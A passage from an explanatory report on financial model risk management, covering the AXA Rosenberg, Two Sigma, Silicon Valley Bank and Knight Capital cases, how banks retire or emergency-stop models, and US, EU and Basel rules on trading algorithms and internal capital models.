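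All these responses depend on people reporting the faults they discover. AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a model that chose shares largely without human involvement. According to the SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), the firm began using a new version of the part that measured risk in April 2007. Some of its components sent results to the rest of the system as decimals and others as percentages, and two programmers made a mistake in the code meant to put them on the same scale. A risk of 5% could therefore arrive as 0.05 and have almost no effect. As a result, the model gave little weight to the risks that shares have in common, such as belonging to the same industry.

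The firm's tests before launch did not detect the error, and nobody independent of the programmers checked their work. Clients noticed the effects of the error, complaining that their portfolios were doing badly and held too much in certain industries. In June 2009 an employee who was testing the next version found the cause and urged his superiors to fix it immediately. In a separate case against the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, the SEC (2011) found that he had told the staff who knew to keep quiet. He wanted to delay the correction until the new version was ready.

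The firm required staff to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any breakdown in its controls that had cost $25,000. This breakdown caused losses of about $217 million in 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios. The SEC found that the investment committee approved the correction in September 2009 without some of its members knowing that there had been an error. The chief executive learned of the error in November, and the clients in April 2010.

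The firm repaid the losses and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither the firm nor Rosenberg admitted or denied the findings. The SEC (2012) later disclosed that it had taken no action against one senior executive, partly because he had argued for telling the chief executive. A reporting rule that relies on staff going over the founder's head will often fail, so staff need a way to report problems that doesn't go through him. A validator or auditor who reports to the board could have provided one.

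### Access to live models at Two Sigma

Employees at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, had identified vulnerabilities in its models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that two of the firm's companies had settled charges that they failed to deal with the known vulnerabilities.

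Staff at Two Sigma could, without authorization, change how a model already in use behaved, which made any earlier approval much less meaningful. One employee changed more than a dozen models, and as a result the firm made investments it would not otherwise have made. The SEC faulted Two Sigma for having no written procedures to fix the access vulnerabilities and for failing to supervise the employee.

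In September 2025 the SEC charged the model developer Jian Wu over the changes. According to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025), the SEC alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 he secretly manipulated at least 14 models he had created or helped to create. The SEC says he did it to obtain millions of dollars in pay. If the alleged dates are right, the changes began more than two and a half years after Two Sigma's employees had identified the weakness, so the firm had ample time to prevent them.

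Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and the two companies agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the charges. Limiting access to the models would plausibly have cost far less than the losses and penalties combined.

Checking directly whether the model in use is the one the committee approved is a much better way to catch this kind of change than measuring performance. Investment returns vary so much that an altered model can do well for months, and a firm has little reason to investigate a model that is making money. A program can do the check by computing a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The firm records the hash of the approved model and all its settings, then recalculates the hash every night from the model in use. If the two differ, somebody has changed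 the model or its settings. The check requires no judgement about finance, so software can suspend the model automatically until a person explains the difference. It works only if the people who build the models cannot also edit the record of approved hashes.

The SEC also found that Two Sigma had violated the agency's whistleblower protection rule. InvestmentNews reports that the firm's terms could have identified people who had complained to the authorities, and might have deterred others who feared losing payments after they left. The SEC treated this as a separate matter, but it bears on monitoring because an employee who knows about a weakness and sees the firm ignore it for years may be the only person able to alert anyone outside.

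### Silicon Valley Bank's new assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from young technology companies and lent to them, and its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The bank invested much of the new money in mortgage-backed securities with many years to run. The borrowers would almost certainly pay, but the securities would lose value if interest rates rose. The bank failed in March 2023. The following month, the Federal Reserve, its main supervisor, criticized both the bank and itself in a published review.

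The bank measured the effect of interest rate changes in two ways. It estimated its net interest income over the next year, which is what it earns on loans and securities minus what it pays for funding. This shows what will happen to profits soon. It also estimated the economic value of its equity, which is today's value of all future payments from its assets minus today's value of everything it will have to pay out. This shows whether the bank's assets and debts are badly mismatched over many years.

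The calculation relies on duration, a measure of how sensitive an asset's value is to interest rates. An asset with a duration of four years loses about 4% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. At the end of 2022, the securities the group intended to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. They amounted to roughly $91 billion, so each further rise of one point would have reduced their value by more than $5 billion.

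Deposits work in the opposite direction. If customers leave their money in accounts that pay no interest, those deposits become more valuable to a bank as rates rise, because borrowing elsewhere would cost more. The size of the gain depends on how long the customers stay, which the bank has to estimate.

This estimate can determine whether a bank is within its risk limit. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion with a duration of four years, and deposits of $90 billion with a duration of two. If rates rise by one point, the assets lose $4 billion in value and the present value of the deposits falls by $1.8 billion. The bank's equity therefore falls by $2.2 billion, from $10 billion to $7.8 billion, or 22%. If the bank's limit is a 15% fall, it is in breach. Suppose its managers then decide that depositors will stay longer, and raise the duration of the deposits to three years. The estimated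 fall in equity shrinks to $1.3 billion, or 13%, which is within the limit, even though the bank's assets and deposits are the same as before.

Silicon Valley Bank's managers did much the same in April 2022. The group had exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. The managers responded by assuming a longer duration for deposits, based on a consultant's study and some analysis of their own. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the same review, calls the change poorly supported. Most of the deposits were recent, so the bank had little history for judging how long they would stay, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly.

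At the same time, the managers were increasing the actual risk. Between March and July 2022 they removed all the bank's hedges, contracts that would have protected it against rising rates, to preserve its income in case rates fell. Rates kept rising and customers moved money into accounts that paid interest, so the measure of economic value soon breached its limits again despite the new assumption.

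The managers did something similar with the bank's liquidity stress test, which estimates whether the bank would have enough cash if many depositors left. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. In October they changed two sets of assumptions, which reduced the estimated need for cash by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish their intent, but said changing assumptions was not an appropriate way to get back within a limit.

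### Which model the managers believed

The managers had some reasons to doubt the measure of economic value. The bank modelled only the simplest changes in interest rates, did not back-test its results, and had never clearly explained how it set the limits. A defender could say the managers had found a weak assumption in a crude model and improved it, as a good model owner should.

But the managers trusted a worse measure, a model of net interest income. It predicted that rising rates would increase the bank's earnings, which instead fell in late 2022. That November, the Federal Reserve told the bank that its simulations were unreliable because they predicted changes in the wrong direction. The managers had revised the other model, whose results were unfavorable, and relied on this one without testing either properly. Their pay encouraged this, because it depended on short-term earnings and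 share returns and included no measure of risk.

Almost nobody could stop them. The board's statement of how much risk the bank would accept covered net interest income but not economic value. A board committee received reports of the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them. The bank's financial risk staff worked with the business more than they challenged it. Its internal auditors had reported problems with the models since December 2020 but lacked the standing to get those problems fixed.

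The supervisors also did not intervene in time. An internal report at the end of 2021 had already noted the breach of the economic-value limits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. In January 2022 the bank told its supervisors that it was considering the new assumption about deposits, and they recorded no concern. When the bank failed, they still rated its management of market risk satisfactory, although they had decided to downgrade it.

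The bank also stopped showing investors the measure. It had included the measure in its annual reports for a decade but left it out of the one it published two weeks before it collapsed, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*.

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when the authorities closed the bank. About 94% of the group's deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did.

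It is hard to say how much difference a better response to the model would have made. By April 2022 rates were already rising, and accounting rules made it costly to sell securities. If the bank had sold some of those it had promised to hold to maturity, it would generally have had to recognise the losses on all of them. Its concentrated group of uninsured depositors might also have fled even if the losses had been smaller. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) likewise attributes the failure to several factors, including rapid growth and weak controls. But the managers could at least have kept the hedges, which the altered model made it easier to remove. The hedges would have offset some of the losses that led to the announcement.

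### A fault ignored and a warning removed

AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma had faulty models or controls and failed to repair them promptly. Silicon Valley Bank's measure of economic value was crude but correctly showed the danger, and its managers acted contrary to it. A rule requiring a quick response to monitoring results would have helped at the first two firms but not at Silicon Valley Bank, where managers did respond by commissioning a study, revising the model and clearing the breach.

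A firm needs deadlines for dealing with known faults and a way to report them that bypasses anyone who would rather wait. Two Sigma could have required that any weakness still unfixed after 90 days be reported to its most senior managers, who would have had to fix it, stop using the affected models, or sign a statement accepting the risk. Some might have signed, but they would have had to sign again every 90 days for more than four years, and the risk would have become harder to justify each time.

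Changes that remove a warning need a different safeguard. Like Silicon Valley Bank's later change, JPMorgan's new VaR model in 2012 brought an office back within its limit while its positions stayed the same. A bank can't simply forbid such changes, because a model that shows a breach may be wrong, and acting on a false breach can waste a lot of money on unnecessary hedges. A useful test is to ask whether the managers would have adopted the same assumption if it had made the breach worse. They can't prove that they would have, so someone with no stake in the result should decide.

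The bank can also report both figures until an independent validator has approved the change. An overlay already does this because it shows the correction beside the model's estimate, whereas a new assumption inside the model replaces the old figure. In the example above, the directors would have seen an estimated fall of 22% under the old assumption and 13% under the new one, against a limit of 15%. They could have asked why the two figures differed, or whether the bank had sold any bonds, without understanding duration.

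## Retiring a model and stopping one at once

Sometimes a bank should respond to bad monitoring results by stopping use of the model. If it has time to plan, it can take several months, keeping the model running while it prepares a replacement and finds everything that depends on the old one. In an emergency, it has to stop the model first and deal with the consequences afterwards. An emergency stop leaves the code and data feeds in place so that staff can switch the model back on, whereas nobody should be able to switch a retired model back on by accident.

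The trading firm Knight Capital failed both to retire a piece of software properly and to stop it at once. The firm stopped using the software in 2003 but didn't remove it. When it started running again in 2012, the firm took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million.

### Retiring the loan model

The supervisors' texts described earlier give little guidance on how to retire a model, so a bank has to work out most of the steps. Suppose the invented bank's loan model has been in use for four years. The analysts have recalibrated it twice, but it now ranks only 73% of pairs of borrowers correctly, down from 79%, and a rebuilt model ranks 80% correctly. That is a good reason to retire it. A bank may also have to retire a model because it no longer offers the product, because a new law bans one of the inputs, or because the supplier of a bought model withdraws it.

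The committee that approved the model should decide whether to retire it, since it can commit the departments that will have to do the work. The head of consumer lending and the head of model risk can each propose retirement. The head of model risk needs that power because the head of consumer lending might not propose retiring a model whose mistakes increase lending. The committee chooses 30 September as the model's last day and puts one employee in charge of the removal.

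She first finds out who uses the estimates. The inventory lists only the program that decides applications and the screens that loan officers see. She checks this against the logs of every program and person that has read the estimates in the past 13 months, because a shorter period could miss a program that runs once a year. She finds that the estimates also feed the finance department's forecast of loan losses, the collections team's list of whom to phone first, and a spreadsheet that marketing uses to choose customers for credit-card offers. She also switches the estimates off for an hour on a quiet afternoon to see who reports a problem.

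Some of these users can't simply switch to the new model. Suppose the old model gives 30,000 borrowers an average default probability of 4.0% and the new one gives them 4.6%. At $4,000 per default, the finance department's forecast of losses rises from $4.8 million to about $5.5 million, even though the borrowers haven't changed. The finance director will want to know about this increase before she closes the quarter's accounts.

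In August and September the bank runs the two models in parallel. Both score every application, but the bank acts only on the old model's estimates. The models disagree about 500 of the 8,400 applications. Loan officers read 100 of those files and find that the new model treats a blank employment date as a job that began that day. The earlier tests missed this because the historical data had no blanks. The parallel run can't show which model better predicts who will repay, since that takes two years, but it is a good way to find mistakes of this kind.

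The new model takes over all applications on 1 October. Customers who already have a written offer keep it, even if the new model would have refused them.

Technicians then delete the old model's code from every live server, cut its data feeds, cancel the scheduled programs that ran it, close the accounts it used, and revoke its permissions. They also look for any setting elsewhere in the bank's software that could still start the model. Nobody should reuse such a setting for another purpose until the technicians have finished.

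After deleting a retired model's live code, the bank keeps a copy of the last version, with its data, validation reports and the committee's reasons for retiring it, in storage that no live system can reach. A customer whom the bank refused in the model's final week may complain a year later, and the bank will need to reproduce her score.

Finally, someone who did not help remove the model checks that it is gone. The checker obtains a separate list of servers, because the technicians would have missed any server that was not on theirs. The checker searches each server for the model's files by their hashes, then sends a test application to the model's old address to confirm that nothing answers. The inventory entry changes to "retired" only after these checks. The checker repeats the search after the end of the financial year, when rarely used programs run.

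### Why failing models stay in use

*Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (Joseph Breeden, 2025) describes a "reluctance to disconnect" at firms that have no backup system. Backups are expensive, so few firms maintain them. Without one, shutting down a faulty system is so costly that a firm tends to keep using it long after someone has identified the fault. Breeden, who runs the modelling company that published the paper, supports this point with an argument rather than data.

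The invented bank's figures support the argument. At 30,000 loans a year, a 3% default rate, $300 earned on each repaid loan and $4,000 lost on each default, the bank makes about $20,500 per working day. Suppose a fault in the model adds $12,000 a day in losses from bad loans. The bank still makes $8,500 a day, so if its only alternative is to stop lending, its managers have a financial reason to keep using the model. But if the old scorecard is ready for use and would earn $16,000 a day, keeping the faulty model costs the bank $7,500 a day, or $450,000 over the 60 working days that a repair might take.

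If keeping the scorecard ready costs $150,000 a year, it pays for itself only if the bank has a failure like this at least once every three years. Managers who have never seen such a failure may well decide to save the money. The calculation leaves out the harm to people who took on loans they couldn't repay.

Breeden recommends that firms decide in advance what will trigger a model's disconnection, and that they give the fallback model a very small share of the real work so they can monitor it like any other model. If the fallback is human staff, the firm must be able to hire and train them in time. He wants regulators to consider making such plans a condition of using large language models. His reasoning also applies to credit models.

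A firm can keep a fallback model and still follow the advice to remove old code, because a model that handles 2% of applications is still in use, with an owner, tests and an inventory entry. The danger arises when a firm has stopped testing a model but its systems can still start it.

Sunk costs are another reason banks delay retiring a model. If the bank spent $2 million on a model that the head of consumer lending championed, she will probably want to keep it for another quarter. Keeping the model won't recover the money, so the committee should ask whether it would approve the model if someone proposed it today.

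A model becomes harder to retire each year as more teams depend on it. Finance wants to wait until it has closed the annual accounts, marketing until its campaign ends, and collections until it has hired a new analyst. Each request is reasonable, but together they can keep a bad model running for another year. This is easiest to prevent before teams depend on the model, by treating every new user of its estimates as a new use that needs approval.

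### What an emergency stop leaves behind

A trading program often has unfilled orders waiting on an exchange. A kill switch may cancel those orders, block the program from sending new ones, or shut the program down. Staff need to know which it does, because a program left running may send the cancelled orders again.

Stopping a model doesn't reverse the trades it has completed. Suppose a program that should buy 100,000 shares at $20 buys 2 million before a trader stops it. The bank now owns $38 million of shares it doesn't want. If it sells them at once and pushes the price down by 3%, it loses more than $1.1 million, but if it waits, the market may fall further. Somebody has to choose, preferably using a plan the bank wrote beforehand.

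Stopping a program can also do more harm than letting it run. Suppose customers have sold a bank $50 million of shares, and a program is offsetting the risk by selling futures, contracts that gain value for the seller if the market falls. If somebody stops it after it has sold $20 million of them, the bank has $30 million unprotected. A 5% fall would then cost the bank $1.5 million, which is probably more than it would have lost if the program had kept hedging, even badly.

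Suppose a model normally blocks 80% of the $500,000 of fraudulent card payments that criminals attempt each day. If a fault reduces this to 40%, the model still blocks $200,000 a day. If the bank switched it off, the bank would have to either let that $200,000 through as well or decline every card payment, including those from genuine customers. The bank should keep the faulty model running until it has a better replacement, perhaps a simple rule that blocks unusually large payments.

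The loan model is easier to stop because an applicant can usually wait a day or two. Existing borrowers aren't affected, and the bank honours the offers it has already made. Loan officers review new applications. If the bank can't spare the roughly five full-time staff needed to review them all, it should tell applicants about the delay rather than refuse them. Suspending an AI agent halfway through a task raises similar questions about unfinished work.

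Anyone responsible for watching a trading program should be able to stop it without asking permission, but restarting it should require someone more senior or more independent. Stopping too late can destroy the firm, while a mistaken stop usually loses it only a little business. But a trader who expects to lose her bonus over a false alarm will wait until she is certain, so managers have to make clear that they won't punish an honest mistake.

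### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. The software that failed was a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges until it has bought or sold the full amount. A router may not count as a model under the American guidance, but the firm had to make the same decisions about installing, checking and removing it as it would for a model.

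According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent orders for 100 at a time, the counter would stop it after the tenth. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if activated.

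In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if Knight had deleted the old code from every server. From 27 July the firm installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

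On the morning of 1 August, Knight received some orders for trading before the market opened. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent staff automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and which staff didn't generally read when they arrived.

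After the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent order after order to the exchanges. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but could not pass this on to the router.

Senior staff at Knight soon saw an unusually large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring program gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

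Knight left the router connected to the market while its technology staff looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response, but the new code had kept Power Peg from running. Orders still arrived with the flag, and now they activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also paid too much or too little.

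The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In the July after the loss, Knight's parent company merged with a rival, GETCO. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

### Where a person could have helped and where only software could

Knight's staff had years to prevent the accident. They could have deleted Power Peg in 2003, and a test in 2005 could have revealed that it no longer stopped when it should. In July 2012, a second technician could have compared the eight servers in a few minutes, and the SEC thought that this check could have prevented the accident.

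The emails gave them another hour and a half. Anyone who knew that the firm had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier should have wondered why its name was appearing in error messages. But the messages went to a group of people who usually ignored them, and a person could have helped only if reading them had been part of somebody's job.

Once the market opened, people were too slow to be the main defence. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $148 million a minute. At that average rate, it would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. Even if an employee had disconnected the router after five minutes, the firm would have been left with about $740 million of positions and, if the loss had grown in proportion, would have lost around $50 million.

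This stage needed an automatic limit. The router could have stopped once it had traded more shares than the customer wanted. A limit on the whole firm's positions, connected to the software that sends orders, would have caught the same fault even if nobody had foreseen it. Knight knew how to build such controls, since it already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

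A person could still have shortened the accident considerably. The staff tried to repair the router while it was trading. Disconnecting it would have stopped the damage and given them time to think, but it would also have interrupted the orders that seven servers were handling correctly. Under pressure, it is hard to accept a certain harm to avoid an uncertain one. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and the SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on this.

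Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### The American market access rule

The law already required automatic limits. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and the first parts applied from July 2011. According to the SEC's 2013 order, the rule requires a broker with direct access to the exchanges to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that are probably mistakes, judging by their price, size or duplication of other orders. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

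Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and decided that it complied. The review mostly listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 eight senior employees signed statements supporting the chief executive's certificate, and he signed it. All of them believed that the firm met the requirements, but the certificate stated, by mistake, only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

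Better wording would not have saved Knight, because the review its executives signed had left out the router. Signing made them more accountable but no better informed. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The European rules for trading algorithms

The EU's rules go into more detail about who decides. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is binding law, unlike the supervisors' guidance on models, and covers trading algorithms whether or not they contain a model. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm that leads to the execution of orders, and each substantial update. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must set limits on the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of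 trading venues it uses. For every material change to the software, the firm must record what was changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

Each year the firm has to validate its algorithms, its approval process and its emergency arrangements. The risk-management staff write the report, the internal audit department checks it if there is one, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies and test whether its systems can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. Knight's monitoring program might well have failed that test, because it fell behind on a busy morning.

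While an algorithm is trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor it, with alerts that appear within five seconds. The European Commission also requires the system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee switches it on again. Leaving the restart to a person is sensible because the software cannot detect whether someone has fixed the cause of the repetition.

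The regulation also requires a kill function, the ability to cancel immediately any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. To use it, the firm must know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is behind each order. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, allows the firm to combine several switches and procedures instead of having a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders or any part of them.

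Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough to save Knight, because millions of its orders had already gone through and its router kept sending more. The European Commission therefore also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself and managing the positions that remain. Firms must test these arrangements every year and be able to shut down without causing disorderly trading. But no article of the regulation expressly requires a firm to delete code it has stopped using, and Knight's original mistake was failing to do so.

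In February 2026 ESMA published new advice on how national supervisors should apply these rules. The advice is non-binding, so the legal requirements stayed the same (ESMA, 2026). It followed a 2024 review of the automatic checks that firms run before an order reaches the market. The authorities began that review after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had such checks, but they set them up and managed them differently, and not always robustly.

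ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes "soft blocks", which traders can override after a warning, from "hard blocks", which they cannot. A limit that the trading desk can lift itself does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones. Any change to the limits should involve risk and compliance staff. This matters because a trader who wants to send a blocked order is usually sure it is correct.

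ESMA also expects firms to catch algorithms stuck in a loop by comparing the total of the small orders an algorithm sends with the original order, a check that would have stopped Power Peg. Firms should also consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill switch, since otherwise they may not discover a mistake in the switch until they need it.

Many firms rent their algorithms from outside suppliers, and in an emergency they may not have time to reach the supplier. ESMA wants contracts to let the firm suspend or end trading unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or help. That means testing whether the firm can stop the trading without the supplier's staff.

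## Decisions taken by supervisors, lawmakers and suppliers

The invented bank's committee can approve, restrict or retire the loan model, but outsiders also make decisions about it. A supervisor can refuse to let the bank use the model to calculate its capital, and lawmakers can set rules for how people oversee it. If the bank rents a model instead of building one, the supplier can change it or switch it off.

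### Permission to calculate capital

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so they can absorb losses. Under the standard Basel formula for ordinary consumer loans, the minimum is 6% of the amount lent, or $18 million on the invented bank's $300 million of new loans.

With its supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own estimates in a different formula. Suppose its model estimates that borrowers have a 4% chance of default, and the bank loses 40% of the loan when one defaults. For these loans, the formula raises the default rate to about 15.6%, to represent a year so bad that a worse one should come only once in a thousand years. Capital has to cover the losses from the difference, so the bank needs (15.6% − 4%) × 40%, or about 4.6% of the amount lent. That comes to $13.9 million, $4.1 million less than under the standard formula.

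A bank therefore has a reason to prefer models with low estimates, and so does its own committee, but a supervisor does not. *Article 143 Permission to use the IRB Approach* (2020), the British version of an article in the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, requires a bank to get permission in advance for each class of loans and each rating system, meaning the models and procedures it uses to grade borrowers. The bank needs permission again before it materially changes the range of loans a system covers. If the invented bank used its loan model to calculate its capital requirements and wanted to extend it from salaried borrowers to freelancers, it might need the supervisor's permission as well as its committee's approval.

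EU supervisors approve trading models one desk at a time, under *Artikel 325az CRR (VO (EU) 2013/575)* (gesetze.legal). A desk is a group of traders who run a common set of positions. The European Commission has separate rules for changes to these models.

Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, supervisors review each bank's permissions to use internal models at least every three years. A bank that no longer meets the conditions must show that the effect is immaterial or present a plan to comply again. If it is unlikely to comply in time, the supervisor revokes the permission or limits it to the areas where the bank does comply.

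If the invented bank lost permission for its model, it could still use it to decide who gets a loan, but would have to hold capital according to the standard formula. The supervisor can veto only models that a bank uses for capital requirements. A rule of this kind would not have stopped Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption about deposits, because that assumption affected an internal limit.

### When a trading desk loses its model

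The rules for trading models go further, because a desk can lose its model without anyone deciding that it should. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to compare each desk's daily losses with its VaR. If losses exceed VaR more than 12 times in 12 months at the 99% level, or more than 30 times at the 97.5% level, the bank must use the standardised approach to calculate capital for all the desk's positions. Both limits are nearly five times the number a sound model should produce by chance.

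The bank counts exceptions once using the desk's actual losses and once using hypothetical losses, which are those the desk would have made if it had kept the previous day's positions unchanged. It then uses the higher count. If a trader sells a falling bond at noon, the actual loss may be small, but the hypothetical loss will show how much the model underestimated the risk of holding the bond. A day for which the bank can't produce a figure also counts as an exception, so the bank has no incentive to lose figures.

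A bank can ask to disregard an exception caused by a risk with too few observed prices to model properly, because it holds separate capital for those risks. That capital has to exceed the whole loss. For example, if a desk with a VaR of €1 million loses €1.5 million, separate capital of €0.8 million would cover the €0.5 million excess, but the exception would still count because the capital is less than the full loss.

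For the bank as a whole, the Committee's graduated scale multiplies modelled risk by 1.50 for four exceptions or fewer, 1.70 for five, and 2.00 for ten or more. If modelled risk is $100 million, the capital requirement is therefore $150 million, $170 million or $200 million. Even at ten exceptions, the supervisor still decides whether to forbid the model.

It makes sense to automate the removal of models only at individual desks, because a mistake there means holding some extra capital, while a mistake across the whole bank could force it to sell assets in a hurry. Every desk can also fall back on the standardised approach, so a supervisor doesn't have to choose between a bad model and no calculation. But if too many desks fail, the whole bank can lose the right to use models, because at least 10% of its market-risk capital must come from desks that qualify to use them.

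### A test of what the model leaves out

Each desk also has to pass a profit and loss attribution test. Banks' risk models are usually simpler than their pricing models, and the test checks whether the simplifications matter. For each of the past 250 trading days, the bank calculates the change in the value of the desk's positions twice, once with each kind of model.

The first measure, the Spearman correlation, ranks the 250 days from worst to best in each series and compares the rankings. A result of 1 means the rankings are identical. The second, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the two series in the share of days that fall below any given figure. If the pricing models show a loss of more than $1 million on 60 days and the risk model on only 25, the gap at that figure is 35 days out of 250, or 0.14.

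| Zone | Correlation | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 |

The two measures detect different faults. A risk model that always reported half the true change would rank the days perfectly but show far too few large losses. If daily changes followed a normal distribution, its gap would be about 0.16, well into the red zone. A model that produced the right number of large losses on the wrong days would have almost no gap but a poor correlation.

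A desk in the red zone must use the standardised approach. To get its model back, it must reach the green zone and have stayed within the limits on exceptions for the past 12 months. Regaining a model is therefore harder than keeping one, since a desk that slips from green to amber doesn't lose its model. A similar argument supports letting any trader stop an algorithm but requiring someone more senior to restart it.

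### Where the trading rules stand

The Basel Committee published the final version of these standards in 2019. Canada and Japan have adopted them. The EU has postponed its version twice, and the law allows no delay beyond 1 January 2027.

In June 2026 the European Commission softened the rules instead. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) would let desks that fail the attribution test keep using their models until the end of 2029. Banks would still run the test, but only for monitoring, and the two sets of figures would legally count as close whatever the result. A desk could still lose its model because of its count of exceptions, which the relief does not cover.

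The Commission argues that desks have failed the attribution test when their models were not necessarily at fault. This is plausible for a desk that hedges nearly all its risk, because its daily gains and losses are so small that a minor simplification in the risk model can change how the days rank. But the test can reveal a missing risk before it has cost the bank anything. Suspending it leaves supervisors to rely on exceptions, which come only after the losses.

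Besides accuracy, the Commission cared about protecting European banks from competitors in countries with later or looser rules. Whether a trading desk in Paris keeps its model may therefore depend partly on what European legislators and regulators expect the United States to do.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act. According to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026), they have three months to object, with a possible three-month extension to early December. In August, the EU's banking authority, the EBA (2026), described the act as still under scrutiny. If the act were blocked, the rules would start on the same date with the attribution test in full force.

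*Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the relief had done little to encourage European banks to use internal models. A bank may be reluctant to spend years building a model under an exemption that ends in 2029. Participants at a mid-October workshop discussed changes to the attribution test, and the EBA could make recommendations before the end of the year, according to *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026).

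As of June, the Commission expected Britain to apply the standardised approach from 2027 and the rules on internal models from 2028. During a transitional period set out in the PRA Rulebook, every desk with permission counts as green, so Britain is also suspending the consequences of the attribution test. American regulators issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026 but gave no start date. Banks in both countries were therefore not yet subject to the new desk-level limits.

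The EU rules also allow for a crisis in which many sound models fail their tests at once. Supervisors can excuse banks from some of the consequences in extraordinary circumstances, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/789* (2025) sets out how the EBA decides whether such circumstances exist. The EBA must find severe cross-border stress, or a major change in how markets behave, that probably makes the test results a poor guide to the models' quality. A jump in volatility is not enough by itself. The EBA compares volatility with the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, and considers how suddenly the stress began and whether prices that used to move separately started to move together.

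Without such an exception, banks across Europe might all need more capital in the same bad month and start a sell-off like that of August 2007. But models are most likely to be wrong in a crisis, and a bank can always blame a failed test on the market. Giving the decision to an authority that doesn't own the models is a reasonable compromise.

### The EU AI Act and credit scores

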